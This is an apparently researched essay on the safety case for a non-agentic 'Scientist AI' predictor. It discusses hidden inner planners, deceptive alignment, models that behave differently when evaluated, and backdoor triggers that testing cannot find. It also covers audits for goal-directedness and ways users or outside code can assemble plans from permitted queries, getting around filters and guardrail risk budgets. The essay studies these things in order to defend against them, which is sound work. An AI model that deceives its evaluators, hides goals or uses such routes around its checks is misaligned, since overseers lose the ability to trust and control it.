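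The design has two further defences. First, the predictor has no memory between queries, so a hidden planner couldn't pass information from one query to the next. But the same weights answer every query, so it could still follow a fixed rule such as "understate the risk of any plan that adds computing power". Second, the authors expect the Explainer's stated reasons to expose most hidden aims. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words, and they describe the general problem of getting a network to report everything it knows as only partly solved.

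### Would an inner planner look outside?

A hidden planner could do harm only if it understood that its choices affect the world. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that it probably wouldn't understand this. They rebut six arguments that a system trained to imitate people would cause human extinction. Several of those arguments involve a sub-agent inside the network.

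One of these arguments, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, supposes that the sub-agent directs the network's attention so as to improve its prediction. To choose well, it needs some model of what its choices do. In the simplest adequate model, they affect only the calculation in progress, and nothing that happens afterward matters. Engineers build computers so that a running program has almost no effect outside itself until it produces its output, and by then the sub-agent's job is done. A richer model that included effects on the rest of the world would therefore explain nothing more, so the sub-agent should learn the simpler one. It could know a great deal about banks and depositors without modeling its own choices as affecting them.

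Cohen and Hutter respond to the objection that a network that understands the world must also understand the computer it runs on. They argue that choosing requires a forecast for every available action, including those the sub-agent doesn't take, while a description of the world as it is contains only the actions that happen. Connecting imagined actions to their imagined effects takes extra machinery that accurate imitation never requires.

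They also argue that a network imitating someone who is setting up a computer factory may need a planning routine to work out which emails that person would send, but that the resulting plan is just a set of values in the machine's memory. Nothing sends the emails, and no one has shown why another part of the network would carry out the plan.

They also address deceptive alignment, the possibility that an inner agent behaves well in training to protect its goals and then pursues them after release. They argue that a network that does well in training must contain a part that computes the right answer. During training the agent only passes that answer on, and "A rock could do that." The agent's weights would be more useful doing something else, so training will tend to repurpose them. The agent can't prevent this, because its only safe choice is to approve the right answer, and that one choice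 gives it no control over how training changes its many weights. They say the argument is not conclusive.

Only some of these arguments apply to the Scientist AI. The point about deception applies fairly well, because training towards the posterior also rewards only the right answer. Cohen and Hutter's simplest argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. This argument does not apply to a predictor that is supposed to understand the world better than people do, because it is not held to human limits.

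Cohen and Hutter's argument about the sub-agent's narrow view is also weaker for the Scientist AI. They expect an imitator's sub-agent not to know how its answers affect the world. The Scientist AI's network has to learn this, because its training includes questions about what would happen if the scaffold released a given answer, and the guardrail uses such questions before every release. A hidden planner would still have to connect its own choices with the released answer named in the question, but that is a much smaller step. The guardrail can't work without this knowledge, so the design has to give up some of the safety that comes from the network not having it.

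### What the argument leaves out

LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The result covers one danger, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals.

Even within that scope, the rarity argument applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors or a few enormous ones. If a single wrong answer to "is it safe to restart the reactor?" could cause a disaster, and one predictor in 100 gives that answer, then one in 100 is dangerous. The theorem still holds for such a harm, but R_shell is at least 0.01.

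The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, because a predictor with no goals would answer a poisoner's question as accurately as a doctor's. It also does not cover adversarial queries, which an attacker designs to exploit the rare cases that the predictor gets wrong. The rewritten training data may help against instructions hidden in documents, because the predictor would receive such an instruction as a record that somebody wrote those words, not as something to obey. An attack on the rewriting software could defeat this protection.

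The paper also sets aside the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, including scaffolds that combine it with an untrusted agent.

Finally, the theorem is about one predictor. Each guardrail estimates the effect of its own system's release, but harm might come from the combined releases of several systems. If developers train on much the same data, a second predictor could also easily miss what the first one missed.

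## Can the restrictions be checked in a trained network?

The argument that a predictor will not acquire goals depends on what its developers did and on what the network learned, so anyone who plans to rely on the predictor needs evidence about both. An auditor can read the interface code, inspect the training data and code, test the network's answers, and examine its internal calculations. The table shows roughly what each check can reveal about each restriction.

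| Restriction | Interface code | Training data and code | Tests of answers | Internal calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning on desired outcomes | Which queries the filter blocks | Whether the examples included such queries | Whether rewording gets a query past the filter | Signs of working back from a goal, which an honest predictor may also show |
| No action outputs | That only numbers come out, and with how many digits | Whether training rewarded the results of choices based on the numbers | Little that the code doesn't already show | Little, because a rating and a move can look the same |
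| Answers insulated from their effects | Which release each query supposes | That no correction passes back through released answers | Whether a supposed release changes beliefs about the past | Whether predicted effects feed into the answer, in principle |
| Myopic scoring | That the predictor keeps no memory between queries | How developers scored answers and chose between versions | Whether the network gives up accuracy now to make later predictions easier | Whether early steps prepare for later ones, as in some language models |

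### What code and records show

Interface code is the easiest part to check. An auditor can confirm that the scaffold returns a number of fixed length, that the guardrail runs before every release, and that the predictor has nowhere to store information between queries. The same query should produce the same answer regardless of the day it is sent or the queries that came before it.

A few lines of the training code matter much more than the rest. The Scientist AI design needs one line that stops errors about the future from changing beliefs about the past, and another that selects which saved version of the network to keep. Bengio and colleagues allow that selection to depend only on measurements made with the fixed training data. An auditor can read both lines, and should also confirm that this is the code that ran.

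Decisions that people make outside the code are harder to audit. A developer who drops versions because customers complain is selecting for the effects of answers, even if an audit of the code finds no problem. To detect this, the auditor would need a record of every version and the reason any version was dropped.

The training data need a similar check, because the consequences of released answers are allowed only in a later version's training data. The auditor has to know when each record arrived and whether it describes something that the version in training helped to cause.

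Even complete records show only what training rewarded. A network can learn methods that nobody asked for if they make its answers more accurate.

### Predicting a planner can take planning

Suppose someone asks how likely a taxi driver is to turn left at the next junction, given that she wants to reach the station. The condition includes her current goal but not her arrival, so a filter on desired outcomes would probably allow the query.

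A city with 10,000 junctions has about 100 million pairs of starting points and destinations, and the training data will include only some of them. If the driver knows the city well, an accurate network has to work out good routes for the other pairs. It could do this by finding the turns that are most likely given that the journey ends at the station. The filter would block this outcome-conditioned query if a user submitted it, but the network runs it internally to answer a permitted question.

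An auditor who rejected every network that plans internally would therefore reject some of the most accurate ones. The guardrail also needs to be able to plan, because it has to predict what a competent attacker would do with an answer. The auditor needs to know whose goals the planning serves and whether it distorts the answers.

### Evidence that networks look ahead

Some of the evidence comes from networks that play games. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Jenner and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal state, on the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The probes found the best moves up to three ply ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares,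 and found internal patterns that encode the sequence of box moves that solves the puzzle.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the earlier chess analysis to longer plans and alternative moves, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism a Sokoban network uses to plan. But developers trained these networks to play well, so it isn't surprising that they plan. Language models are a better comparison for the Scientist AI, because their training begins with predicting text.

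The best-known study of planning in a language model is by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes its design. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model chose the rhyme before it reached the end of the line.

To find out, they used a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of features, chosen from 30 million. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed those features and added one for "green", trying this at one position in the text at a time. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new rhyme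 word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

This is good evidence of look-ahead because the researchers changed the supposed plan and the ending changed with it. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either their method missed some of the features, or the model doesn't always plan.

Newer studies suggest that the effect depends on the model and its size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports on probes trained to predict the second line's rhyme word from a model's internal state. If the model prepares the rhyme at the line break, a probe there should do better than one at the first word of the new line. In Google's Gemma-3 models, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 38 points with 27 billion. A probe shows only that the information is present, though, and the model may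 not use it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) compares two models of similar size. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, and researchers can change the rhyme by intervening there. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at line breaks, and intervening there doesn't change the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a recognisable rhyming circuit in the larger Qwen-3 models, but those models begin the second line "with little planning". In one example, features for the approaching end of the line became active about halfway through the line.

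Jacopin looked for the Anthropic result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. Of 444 combinations of poem and alternative rhyme, 247 showed a detectable effect. In all 247, the effective position was the last one before the rhyme word, where a model could simply be choosing its next word. When Jacopin instead added a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the model began the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later didn't change.

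This method finds features by the words they promote, so it could miss a plan stored in some other form. Jacopin therefore ran another test that didn't rely on features, copying the model's entire internal state at the line break from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. Jacopin interprets these results as limiting where the Anthropic finding applies, not as refuting it.

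Together, the studies make it fairly likely that larger language models look ahead at least sometimes. An auditor therefore shouldn't clear a large predictor because a small version showed no signs of planning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining what happens inside networks, describes a "substantial gap" between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems. The rhyme researchers also knew what to look for and roughly where, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden aim may know neither.

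### Why look-ahead is not yet a goal

When a model trains on an existing poem, a "rabbit" feature at the line break is a forecast of how the poet ended the next line, and it helps the model predict the words that lead up to the rhyme. The same feature becomes a plan when software uses the model to write, because each new word then comes from the model's own predictions.

Scoring each word separately doesn't prevent this. In a standard language model, the calculations for a later word use results from earlier positions, so training on the later word can also adjust those earlier calculations. Training can therefore teach the model to prepare for a rhyme several words ahead. But the training text is fixed, so the model can't make later words easier to predict by changing them. Krueger and colleagues' program, by contrast, gave a wrong answer to make the next number predictable.

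The aim of this look-ahead also comes from the context. The rhyme feature in Gemma 2 9B is not active after the second line of a couplet, when no rhyme is due. Similarly, if the taxi driver wants to go to the airport, the predictor should work out routes there. If the network had its own goal, that goal would influence answers in many contexts and sometimes make them less accurate. For example, the predictor might overstate the chance that drivers pass a particular petrol station, wherever they were going.

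Looking for answers that change when they shouldn't is a better test of a language model than asking it whether it wants money or fears being shut down. Asking would prove little, because a model that accurately predicts the words of an ambitious character will say that it wants money even if nothing in the network pursues money.

### Tests of causal isolation

One such test checks the rule from Bengio and colleagues that supposing a release must not change the predictor's beliefs about the past. An auditor asks the predictor the same question about the past under several supposed releases.

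Suppose there is a 30% chance that a bank's reserves fell last month. If they fell, its forecaster publishes a high forecast of a bank run 80% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time. Someone who sees a high forecast should then put the chance that the reserves fell at

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%

If the query is do(release a high forecast), the probability should stay at 30%. A predictor that gives 77% both for this query and for one that conditions on observing a high forecast is treating the intervention as an observation.

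A network that ignored everything after "do" would pass this test, so the auditor also needs a question whose answer should change. One such question is the chance of a bank run this week, because depositors will react to the forecast. The auditor should choose topics that did not appear in the training examples written in do notation. Otherwise, the network may only have learned the right response to a familiar type of question.

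Passing the test shows that the predictor can separate causes from effects when asked, but not that it ignores the effects of its own answers when choosing them. A hidden planner could also pass, because answering honestly about last month's reserves would not hinder its plans.

A second test checks for that kind of influence directly. The auditor asks the predictor for the chance that an alloy melts below 900°C, and changes only what the query says will happen after the answer. In one version, the laboratory will give the predictor more computers if the answer is above 50%. In another, it will shut the predictor down, and in a third, nobody will read the answer. None of this can affect the alloy, so the answer should be the same each time. *Discovering Agents* counts an output as a decision if different effects would have changed it. The test applies this criterion to described effects instead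 of real ones.

The auditor has to word the descriptions carefully, because they can also be evidence. A laboratory that offers a reward for a high answer may be trying to sell the alloy, which would be a good reason to revise the estimate. The auditor can avoid this by specifying that a coin toss decided which outcome would follow. For the Scientist AI, the auditor would also have to state the effects in the form that the training data uses only for established facts. If the auditor wrote only that somebody had promised more computers, the predictor could reasonably assign some probability to the promise being broken.

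Repeating the test can reveal small biases. Suppose the difference between the answers to two versions of a question varies with a standard deviation of five percentage points because of irrelevant changes in wording. Over 10,000 independent pairs of questions, the standard error of the average difference is 5/√10,000 = 0.05 points. An average shift of 0.2 points towards the answer that earns more computers would be hard to explain by chance.

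A clean result would still apply only to questions like those in the test. A network could give unbiased answers about alloys but not about banks, where its answers have more influence. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. The Scientist AI has no memory between queries, but it might recognise an artificial question from its wording.

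An auditor could look inside the network by running two versions of the alloy question and copying parts of the internal state from one run to the other, as Jacopin did with poems. If copying the part that represents the promised computers changed the estimate of the melting point, the auditor would know that the promise was influencing the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes this kind of test, called activation patching, as providing strong causal evidence but requiring a lot of computation. Faster methods estimate which internal parts mattered, but their results are often more approximate.

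Consequence-invariance, the requirement that relabelling the future should leave the answers unchanged, is harder to test, and Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour. To prove that a network breaks the rule, an auditor must first find a relabelling that preserves all the prior probabilities. Swapping two real banks would not do this, because they differ in their customers, their loans and much else. The auditor could invent two identical banks and assign their names at random, but a network that treats them equally might still favour a real bank. Bengio and colleagues think it should be possible to build the property into the training objective, so that an auditor could check the mathematics and the code instead.

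They also propose tests with pairs of slightly different statements, to check that the predictor understands the question. The probability that a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry should generally differ from the probability that an engineer said it would. A predictor that gives both the same probability may be imitating people's claims instead of judging whether they are true. Translating a statement should leave its probability unchanged, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. These tests can reveal that a predictor is confused, but a dishonest predictor might still pass all of them.

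### Measures of goal-directedness

An auditor might prefer a numerical measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines one, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which depends on how well a supposed goal predicts the system's behaviour.

The calculation starts with a goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a value. It then constructs a family of imaginary agents that pursue this goal with different levels of skill and otherwise act as randomly as possible. In a single decision, each agent takes an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that action), where a larger β means greater skill. The measure uses the agent that best predicts the real system and compares its predictions with random guessing:

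goal-directedness = average of log m(action) − log(1/N)

Here m(action) is the probability that the best-fitting agent gave to the action the system took, and N is the number of available actions.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that moves at random gets zero, and one that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from it also gets 0.69, because the measure treats avoiding an outcome as equally goal-directed.

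The same calculation can show the difference between a habit and a goal in a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster can announce either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run, and either would be accurate once published. If it always announces 10%, it scores the full 0.69 for the goal of saving banks, although it may just be repeating a number.

Now suppose that for a random half of the banks, the higher forecast saves the bank by prompting a rescue. A forecaster that always announces 10% then saves only half of the banks, and its goal-directedness falls to zero. If it switches to 90% whenever that would save the bank, its goal-directedness stays at 0.69. As in the alloy test, the auditor has to vary the effects of an answer to find out whether they influence the answer.

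The paper proves that a system's measured goal-directedness is zero for any goal its actions cannot affect. A forecaster whose forecasts don't influence the weather therefore gets zero for the goal of making it rain. But an honest forecaster gets a high value for the goal of being accurate, because its forecasts affect its accuracy score. A high value is worrying only for some goals, such as saving a particular bank or getting more computers, so the auditor has to decide which goals to test.

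An auditor with no particular goal in mind can use the measure to search a class of possible goals. For example, a recommendation system might be trying to change its users' preferences in an unknown direction. But a wider class makes it easier to find some goal that fits the behaviour. The measure also depends only on what the system does, so a planner that gives the same answers as an honest predictor throughout the test gets the same score.

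The paper demonstrates the measure only in small experiments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) recommends adding such measurements to evaluations of potentially dangerous models, but calls its own work "quite preliminary" and not yet a basis for reliable evaluations.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from either behaviour or internal mechanisms. One difficulty is that an auditor looking for an unexpected goal has to probe for an objective that nobody has specified. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify that a network has no goals. An auditor can still learn something useful without settling whether the network has goals. If a promise of more computers changes its estimate of an alloy's melting point, the network is unsafe to rely on as a predictor.

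### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose the auditor checks n queries drawn at random from those people submit and finds no violations. If the violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of one in 10,000 and 30,000 queries, that chance is about 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Ruling out a rate of p at this confidence takes about 3/p queries with no violations, or about three million for a rate of one in a million.

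Even a low violation rate can mean many failures in a widely used system. With ten million queries a day, one violation in 10,000 queries would add up to 1,000 a day. The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. That is reasonable for the alloy test, where two answers should match, but less so for a single forecast, because nobody knows what the correct probability was.

Random testing is weakest against rare triggers. Suppose a network understates danger only when a query contains a particular string of ten letters. There are 26^10 such strings, or about 141 trillion, so 30,000 ordinary queries will almost certainly miss the trigger. Someone who knows the string can use it every time, so the violation rate on ordinary queries doesn't show how often that person can cause a violation.

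Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can plant a trigger that no efficient test of the network's answers will find.

Testing the claim that dangerous predictors are rare is a different problem, because the claim covers all the networks that training might have produced. Bengio and colleagues suggest trying to refute it by starting many networks from different random weights, training many others independently, and grouping them by loss. Researchers would then search each group for dangerous predictors, concentrating on the levels of loss that training usually reaches. If they found many in a narrow band of loss, the claim would be false for that band.

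Finding no dangerous networks would be much weaker evidence, and Bengio and colleagues say that such experiments cannot establish the claim on their own. As with queries, if 3,000 networks sampled independently from one band include no dangerous ones, the dangerous fraction of that band is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion networks.

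Sampling the right networks is also difficult. Theorem 5.26 starts from the fraction of dangerous predictors in each band before training, but a network with random weights almost never has a low loss. Training easily produces low-loss networks, but it may change that fraction. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states, or adding controlled noise to training so that it explores many networks.

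They also propose checking whether training could favour dangerous predictors by accident. Researchers would choose a stand-in for danger, such as underestimating the risk in 100 selected questions, and compare networks with similar losses. They would then test whether anything training responds to, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss, predicts which networks make those errors. If it does, training could favour those networks even if no one rewards the errors. If it doesn't, that is some support for the safety argument, at least for that stand-in.

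Researchers would need the exact posterior to identify which networks are dangerous, and nobody can compute it for realistic questions. They could run the experiment in a small artificial world where the exact answers are available, but dangerous predictors might be much more or less common among large networks trained on real data.

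## Can users get a plan out of permitted questions?

Even if a predictor passed every audit, a user could still plan with it. Suppose people can choose between plans A, B and C from the earlier example. The software blocks the question "given that it worked, which plan did they use?" but allows ordinary forecasts, such as "how likely is success if we adopt this plan?" The user asks about each plan, gets 10%, 50% and 95%, and picks C.

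The blocked question would have given C a probability of only 7%, because people rarely try it. Someone who picked a plan at random using that answer's probabilities would succeed 28% of the time, and ten rounds of conditioning would raise this to 94%. Comparing three permitted forecasts gives a success rate of 95%, so it optimises harder than the blocked question. It also gives better advice, because people's habits no longer affect the ranking. And since the user asks what would happen if someone adopted the plan, a memo that merely accompanies high profits isn't treated as their cause.

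The user can even reconstruct the blocked answer. They ask three more permitted questions, about how often people try each plan, and get 90%, 9% and 1%. Multiplying these by the success rates and rescaling to total 100% gives 62%, 31% and 7% again.

Designers can't simply block forward forecasts as well, because doctors need them to compare treatments and the guardrail depends on them too.

Holden Karnofsky, quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, defined a "tool" as a system that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and shows the result to a person. An "agent" does the same calculation but also carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and has no reason to trick the driver into taking one. By this definition, the predictor is still a tool when the user picks plan C, but the whole system becomes an agent if a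 programmer adds one instruction to carry out the highest-rated plan.

### What the ban still achieves

The ban does move the search out of the network. If a user could give a language model the opening of a report on a success and ask for the rest, a complete plan might come back in one reply, with no record of the alternatives. If only forward forecasts are allowed, someone has to name each candidate plan, ask about it and compare the results. Each candidate needs its own query, and the log shows which result the user wanted, which options they considered and why they chose one of them.

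Long plans initially seem to require too many forecasts. A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step has 10^20 versions. At a million forecasts per second, checking them all would take about three million years.

A user can build a plan one step at a time. For each of ten possible first steps, they ask how likely success is if someone takes that step and a competent person continues from there. They keep the best option, add it to the context and ask about the next step. A 20-step plan with ten options at each step takes 10 × 20 = 200 forecasts.

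If the forecasts are exact, the resulting plan is at least as good as the competent person's own. That person's chance of success is an average over the options they might take next, and the best option's chance is at least as high as that average. Choosing the best option therefore never lowers the forecast, and can raise it at each of the 20 steps.

The ban on conditioning on success adds few queries to this total. A user who could condition on success but received only probabilities could also ask about ten options at each of the 20 steps. The ban's main benefit is that the log contains a forecast of success for every option, which is easier to interpret than probabilities that mix each option's success rate with how often it is habitually chosen.

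### When choosing step by step fails

The method's results depend on who is predicted to finish the plan. In the mountain race, the ridge got a lower forecast than the forest because the calculation was based on a runner who would toss a coin at the next fork. If the user specifies a competent runner, the ridge gets the higher forecast.

Competence isn't always enough, because some good plans need several unusual steps in a row. Suppose the usual method works 60% of the time. An unusual one would work 95% of the time, but it needs two steps that people rarely combine. After the first of these steps, a competent person takes the other only one time in 20, and without it the chance of success is 10%. The forecast for the first step is then

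0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%

so the user rejects it in favour of the usual method.

A user who asked about pairs of steps would find the better plan. There are 100 possible pairs at each point, so looking two steps ahead throughout the plan takes about 1,900 forecasts. Looking five steps ahead takes 1.6 million. The number of forecasts therefore depends less on the length of the plan than on how many unusual steps have to work together. This gives some protection against entirely new strategies, but very little against competent versions of familiar ones.

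Choosing the option with the highest forecast also favours options that the predictor overrates. The user may be able to recover by asking again after seeing what happened, as long as the early step can be undone.

### Asking what a skilled agent would do

The user can also ask how likely an expert is to choose each plan, which requires neither conditioning on success nor asking for its probability. If the expert knows the three success rates and wants to succeed, an accurate predictor will give C a high probability, even though most people choose A.

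For a 20-step plan, this again takes about 200 queries, but the network now compares the options internally, as it did when working out a taxi driver's route. The log records which step the expert would probably take, but not why. Banning outcome-conditioned queries could therefore make planning harder to detect if users switch to asking about experts. The resulting plan is limited to what the predicted expert would think of, whereas comparing forward forecasts can lead to a plan that no expert would choose.

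Fornasiere and colleagues proposed stopping the public from asking how an agent would behave. This limit would block the question about the expert. Applied literally, it would also block much else, including forecasts of elections, traffic and bank runs, which all predict what people will do. A narrower rule could cover only imagined agents in the user's own position. The guardrail would still need an exemption, because it has to predict what a capable attacker would do with an answer.

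Bengio and colleagues warned in section 3.1.5 of their 2025 paper that outside code could turn a predictor into an agent by asking it permitted questions and carrying out the answers. The predictor has no memory between queries, but the code can record what happened and include the full record in the next query. They note that this could give the system situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.

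The guarantees in the 2026 paper do not cover such a system. One difficulty Bengio and colleagues mention there is that an agent needs a cautious default action for when the guardrail rejects its proposal. A question-answering service can usually return nothing, but an agent that stops halfway through repairing a power grid may leave it worse than before.

### Checks on each answer

As a technical defence, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the Scientist AI serve as its own guardrail, with one copy judging whether a question to another copy, or the answer from it, is too risky. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. The guardrail considers several interpretations of a safety rule and can reject an answer that probably breaks any plausible one. They recommend a stricter threshold when the estimate of harm is uncertain.

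These checks should work best when a single answer would clearly contribute to harm. They are weaker against a plan that a user assembles from 200 forecasts, because each forecast on its own may look like a routine comparison. The 2026 design allows the guardrail's context to include earlier queries, but doesn't require it. Including them would let the guardrail assess the latest forecast together with the previous 199.

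The query history is useful to the guardrail only if it contains the relevant queries. It will be incomplete if the user also uses another company's predictor or works out part of the plan alone. It also won't show which option the user chose unless a later query reveals it.

### How small permissions add up

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, and each released answer raises its log-odds by 0.01. The guardrail threshold in the earlier example was 0.1, so every answer passes easily. If the effects add, this is what happens:

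| Answers released | Total rise in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 in a million |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 500 | 5 | 148 | 148 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 | about 2% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 3.3 million | about 77% |

Navigation apps show a milder version of this problem. A single suggestion to take a side street does almost no harm, but Gwern points out that when countless drivers follow such suggestions, they change the traffic, and that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse these apps of making it worse.

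The combined effect of several answers isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Telling the same person the same fact twice may do no more harm than telling them once. In other cases, the sum would miss most of the harm. Suppose ten newspapers are about to receive the same alarming forecast about a bank, and any one of them could start a run by printing it. For each newspaper, the guardrail compares releasing the forecast with withholding it, assuming the other nine will still get it. Withholding one copy makes no difference, so the guardrail calculates no increase in harm and releases all ten. The result is a run that withholding every copy would have prevented.

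The separate limit for the whole period of use, A_safe, is meant to cover such combined effects. Bengio and colleagues say designers must either check or assume that the total stays within this limit for each harm and each way of using the system.

If designers knew how the individual effects combined, they could divide the total limit among the answers. If the total limit were 1, each of 1,000 answers could add 0.001. But a service that releases ten million answers would have to limit each to 0.0000001. To enforce that, its predictor would have to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one of 1.0000001 in a million, which seems hopeless for a neural network.

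The guardrail could also keep a running total of the risk that answers add and stop the system once the total reaches a limit. This lets a few riskier answers through while capping the total, but designers have to decide how to count answers that reduce risk. The guardrail counts any reduction as zero, so 500 answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.01 and another 500 that each lower them by 0.01 bring the total to 5, although the overall risk hasn't changed. Letting reductions cancel increases would fix this, but then overestimating how much one answer reduces risk would make room for harmful answers.

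Resetting the total can also defeat its purpose. An allowance of 1 per day permits a rise of 10 over ten days, which again multiplies the odds by about 22,000 if the effects last. Giving each user a separate allowance can fail in a similar way when many users contribute to the same harm, while a shared allowance lets one heavy user use it up for everyone. Bengio and colleagues mention resets, running totals and changing thresholds, but leave them to future work.

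A harm budget still makes more sense than a ban on planning. Someone planning a kitchen renovation would use almost none of it, however many forecasts they requested. But it only covers harms the designers have specified, so a plan to defraud investors could stay within a budget meant only for catastrophes.

### Limits on access, and law

Limiting the number of queries would stop exhaustive searches, but it wouldn't reliably stop a plan that takes only 200 queries. A hospital that compares ten treatments for each of twenty patients also makes 200 queries, so a limit strict enough to stop the plan would block the hospital too. The pattern of queries is more informative than the number, because in step-by-step planning each group of queries builds on the best option from the previous group. But that pattern is also common in legitimate work, such as designing a bridge.

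A provider could therefore give the public a narrow service and let only approved users make long series of related queries. It would also have to protect the trained weights, because the query filter, guardrail and budget are in the code around the network, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run them without that code. Rules for using the predictor also have to bind everyone with access to it, since asking a reckless question takes far fewer resources than training the system.

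Bengio and colleagues stress that technical measures alone cannot deal with misuse or conversion into an agent. They call for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties, but do not say what these should require. One reasonable rule would make whoever runs the surrounding loop responsible for what it does. That person or company chose the goal and wrote the instruction to act, and the provider's logs could help prove it.

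Law would probably work better against companies that add agency for convenience than against criminals or hostile states. Bengio and colleagues concede that regulations and treaties can't entirely prevent hostile actors from turning a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. They give defense against a dangerous superintelligent agent as one reason people might eventually want a safe one.

Regulators would also struggle to see risks that build up across several companies. Lu and Bengio argue that no single organisation or country can observe enough failures and near misses to identify every new risk. They propose common formats for safety evidence, so that trusted organisations can combine records from different systems while protecting confidential information. The combined records could reveal patterns of harm, but probably too slowly to stop a plan already under way.

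### The pressure to add agency

Most people who turn a predictor into an agent will probably do it to get more done. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that customers usually want results, and that advice is only a substitute. For example, someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It (an online companion to a book about AI risk), says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them and because it makes business sense.

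Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose the predictor takes one second to produce a forecast and a person takes 30 seconds to read it and decide what to ask next. A plan that needs 200 forecasts then takes about an hour and three-quarters. Making the predictor infinitely fast would save only about three minutes, but replacing the person with a short program would cut the total to just over three minutes. As the predictor gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay.

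People may also come to add little to the decision. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including simple ones like clicking on the wrong square. Gwern expects users of other tools to check answers less as they come to trust them, and to lose the skill to check them well.

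This argument is strong for tasks with quick, clear results, such as trading or chess. It is weaker where mistakes are rare and serious, or where the law requires a person to take responsibility. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the use of agents in some areas, but expects the pressure to use them to remain. That seems right, because a restriction that makes a service 30 times slower gives every competitor a reason to remove it.

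Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments will learn more efficiently. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. But this compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and leaves open whether people can control what the agent learns to want. A separate component could also choose some of the data, calculations and experiments, with people deciding whether to act on its choices.

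The Scientist AI proposal already includes a limited form of planning, with information as the goal. For scientific research, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a generator to propose experiments, which people then carry out. It would propose an experiment more often the more that experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. A search for information could favour tampering with its source, so the proposal would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and have the guardrail check what the generator proposes.

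Accurate forecasts may also favour giving the predictor more agency. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI itself is an unusually useful resource for someone who asks for the best plan. Suppose the user adds plan D, which gives the predictor access to the company's accounts and lets a program act on its answers. If D would succeed 97% of the time, an accurate predictor will rate it above C, even if the predictor has no hidden goal.

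### Agency that people can see

If people are going to build agents anyway, it may be safer to build them from a predictor, with the goal and the rule for choosing actions written in the surrounding code. The usual alternative is to train a network by rewarding results, which may give it goals that nobody wrote down. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for stronger safety guarantees.

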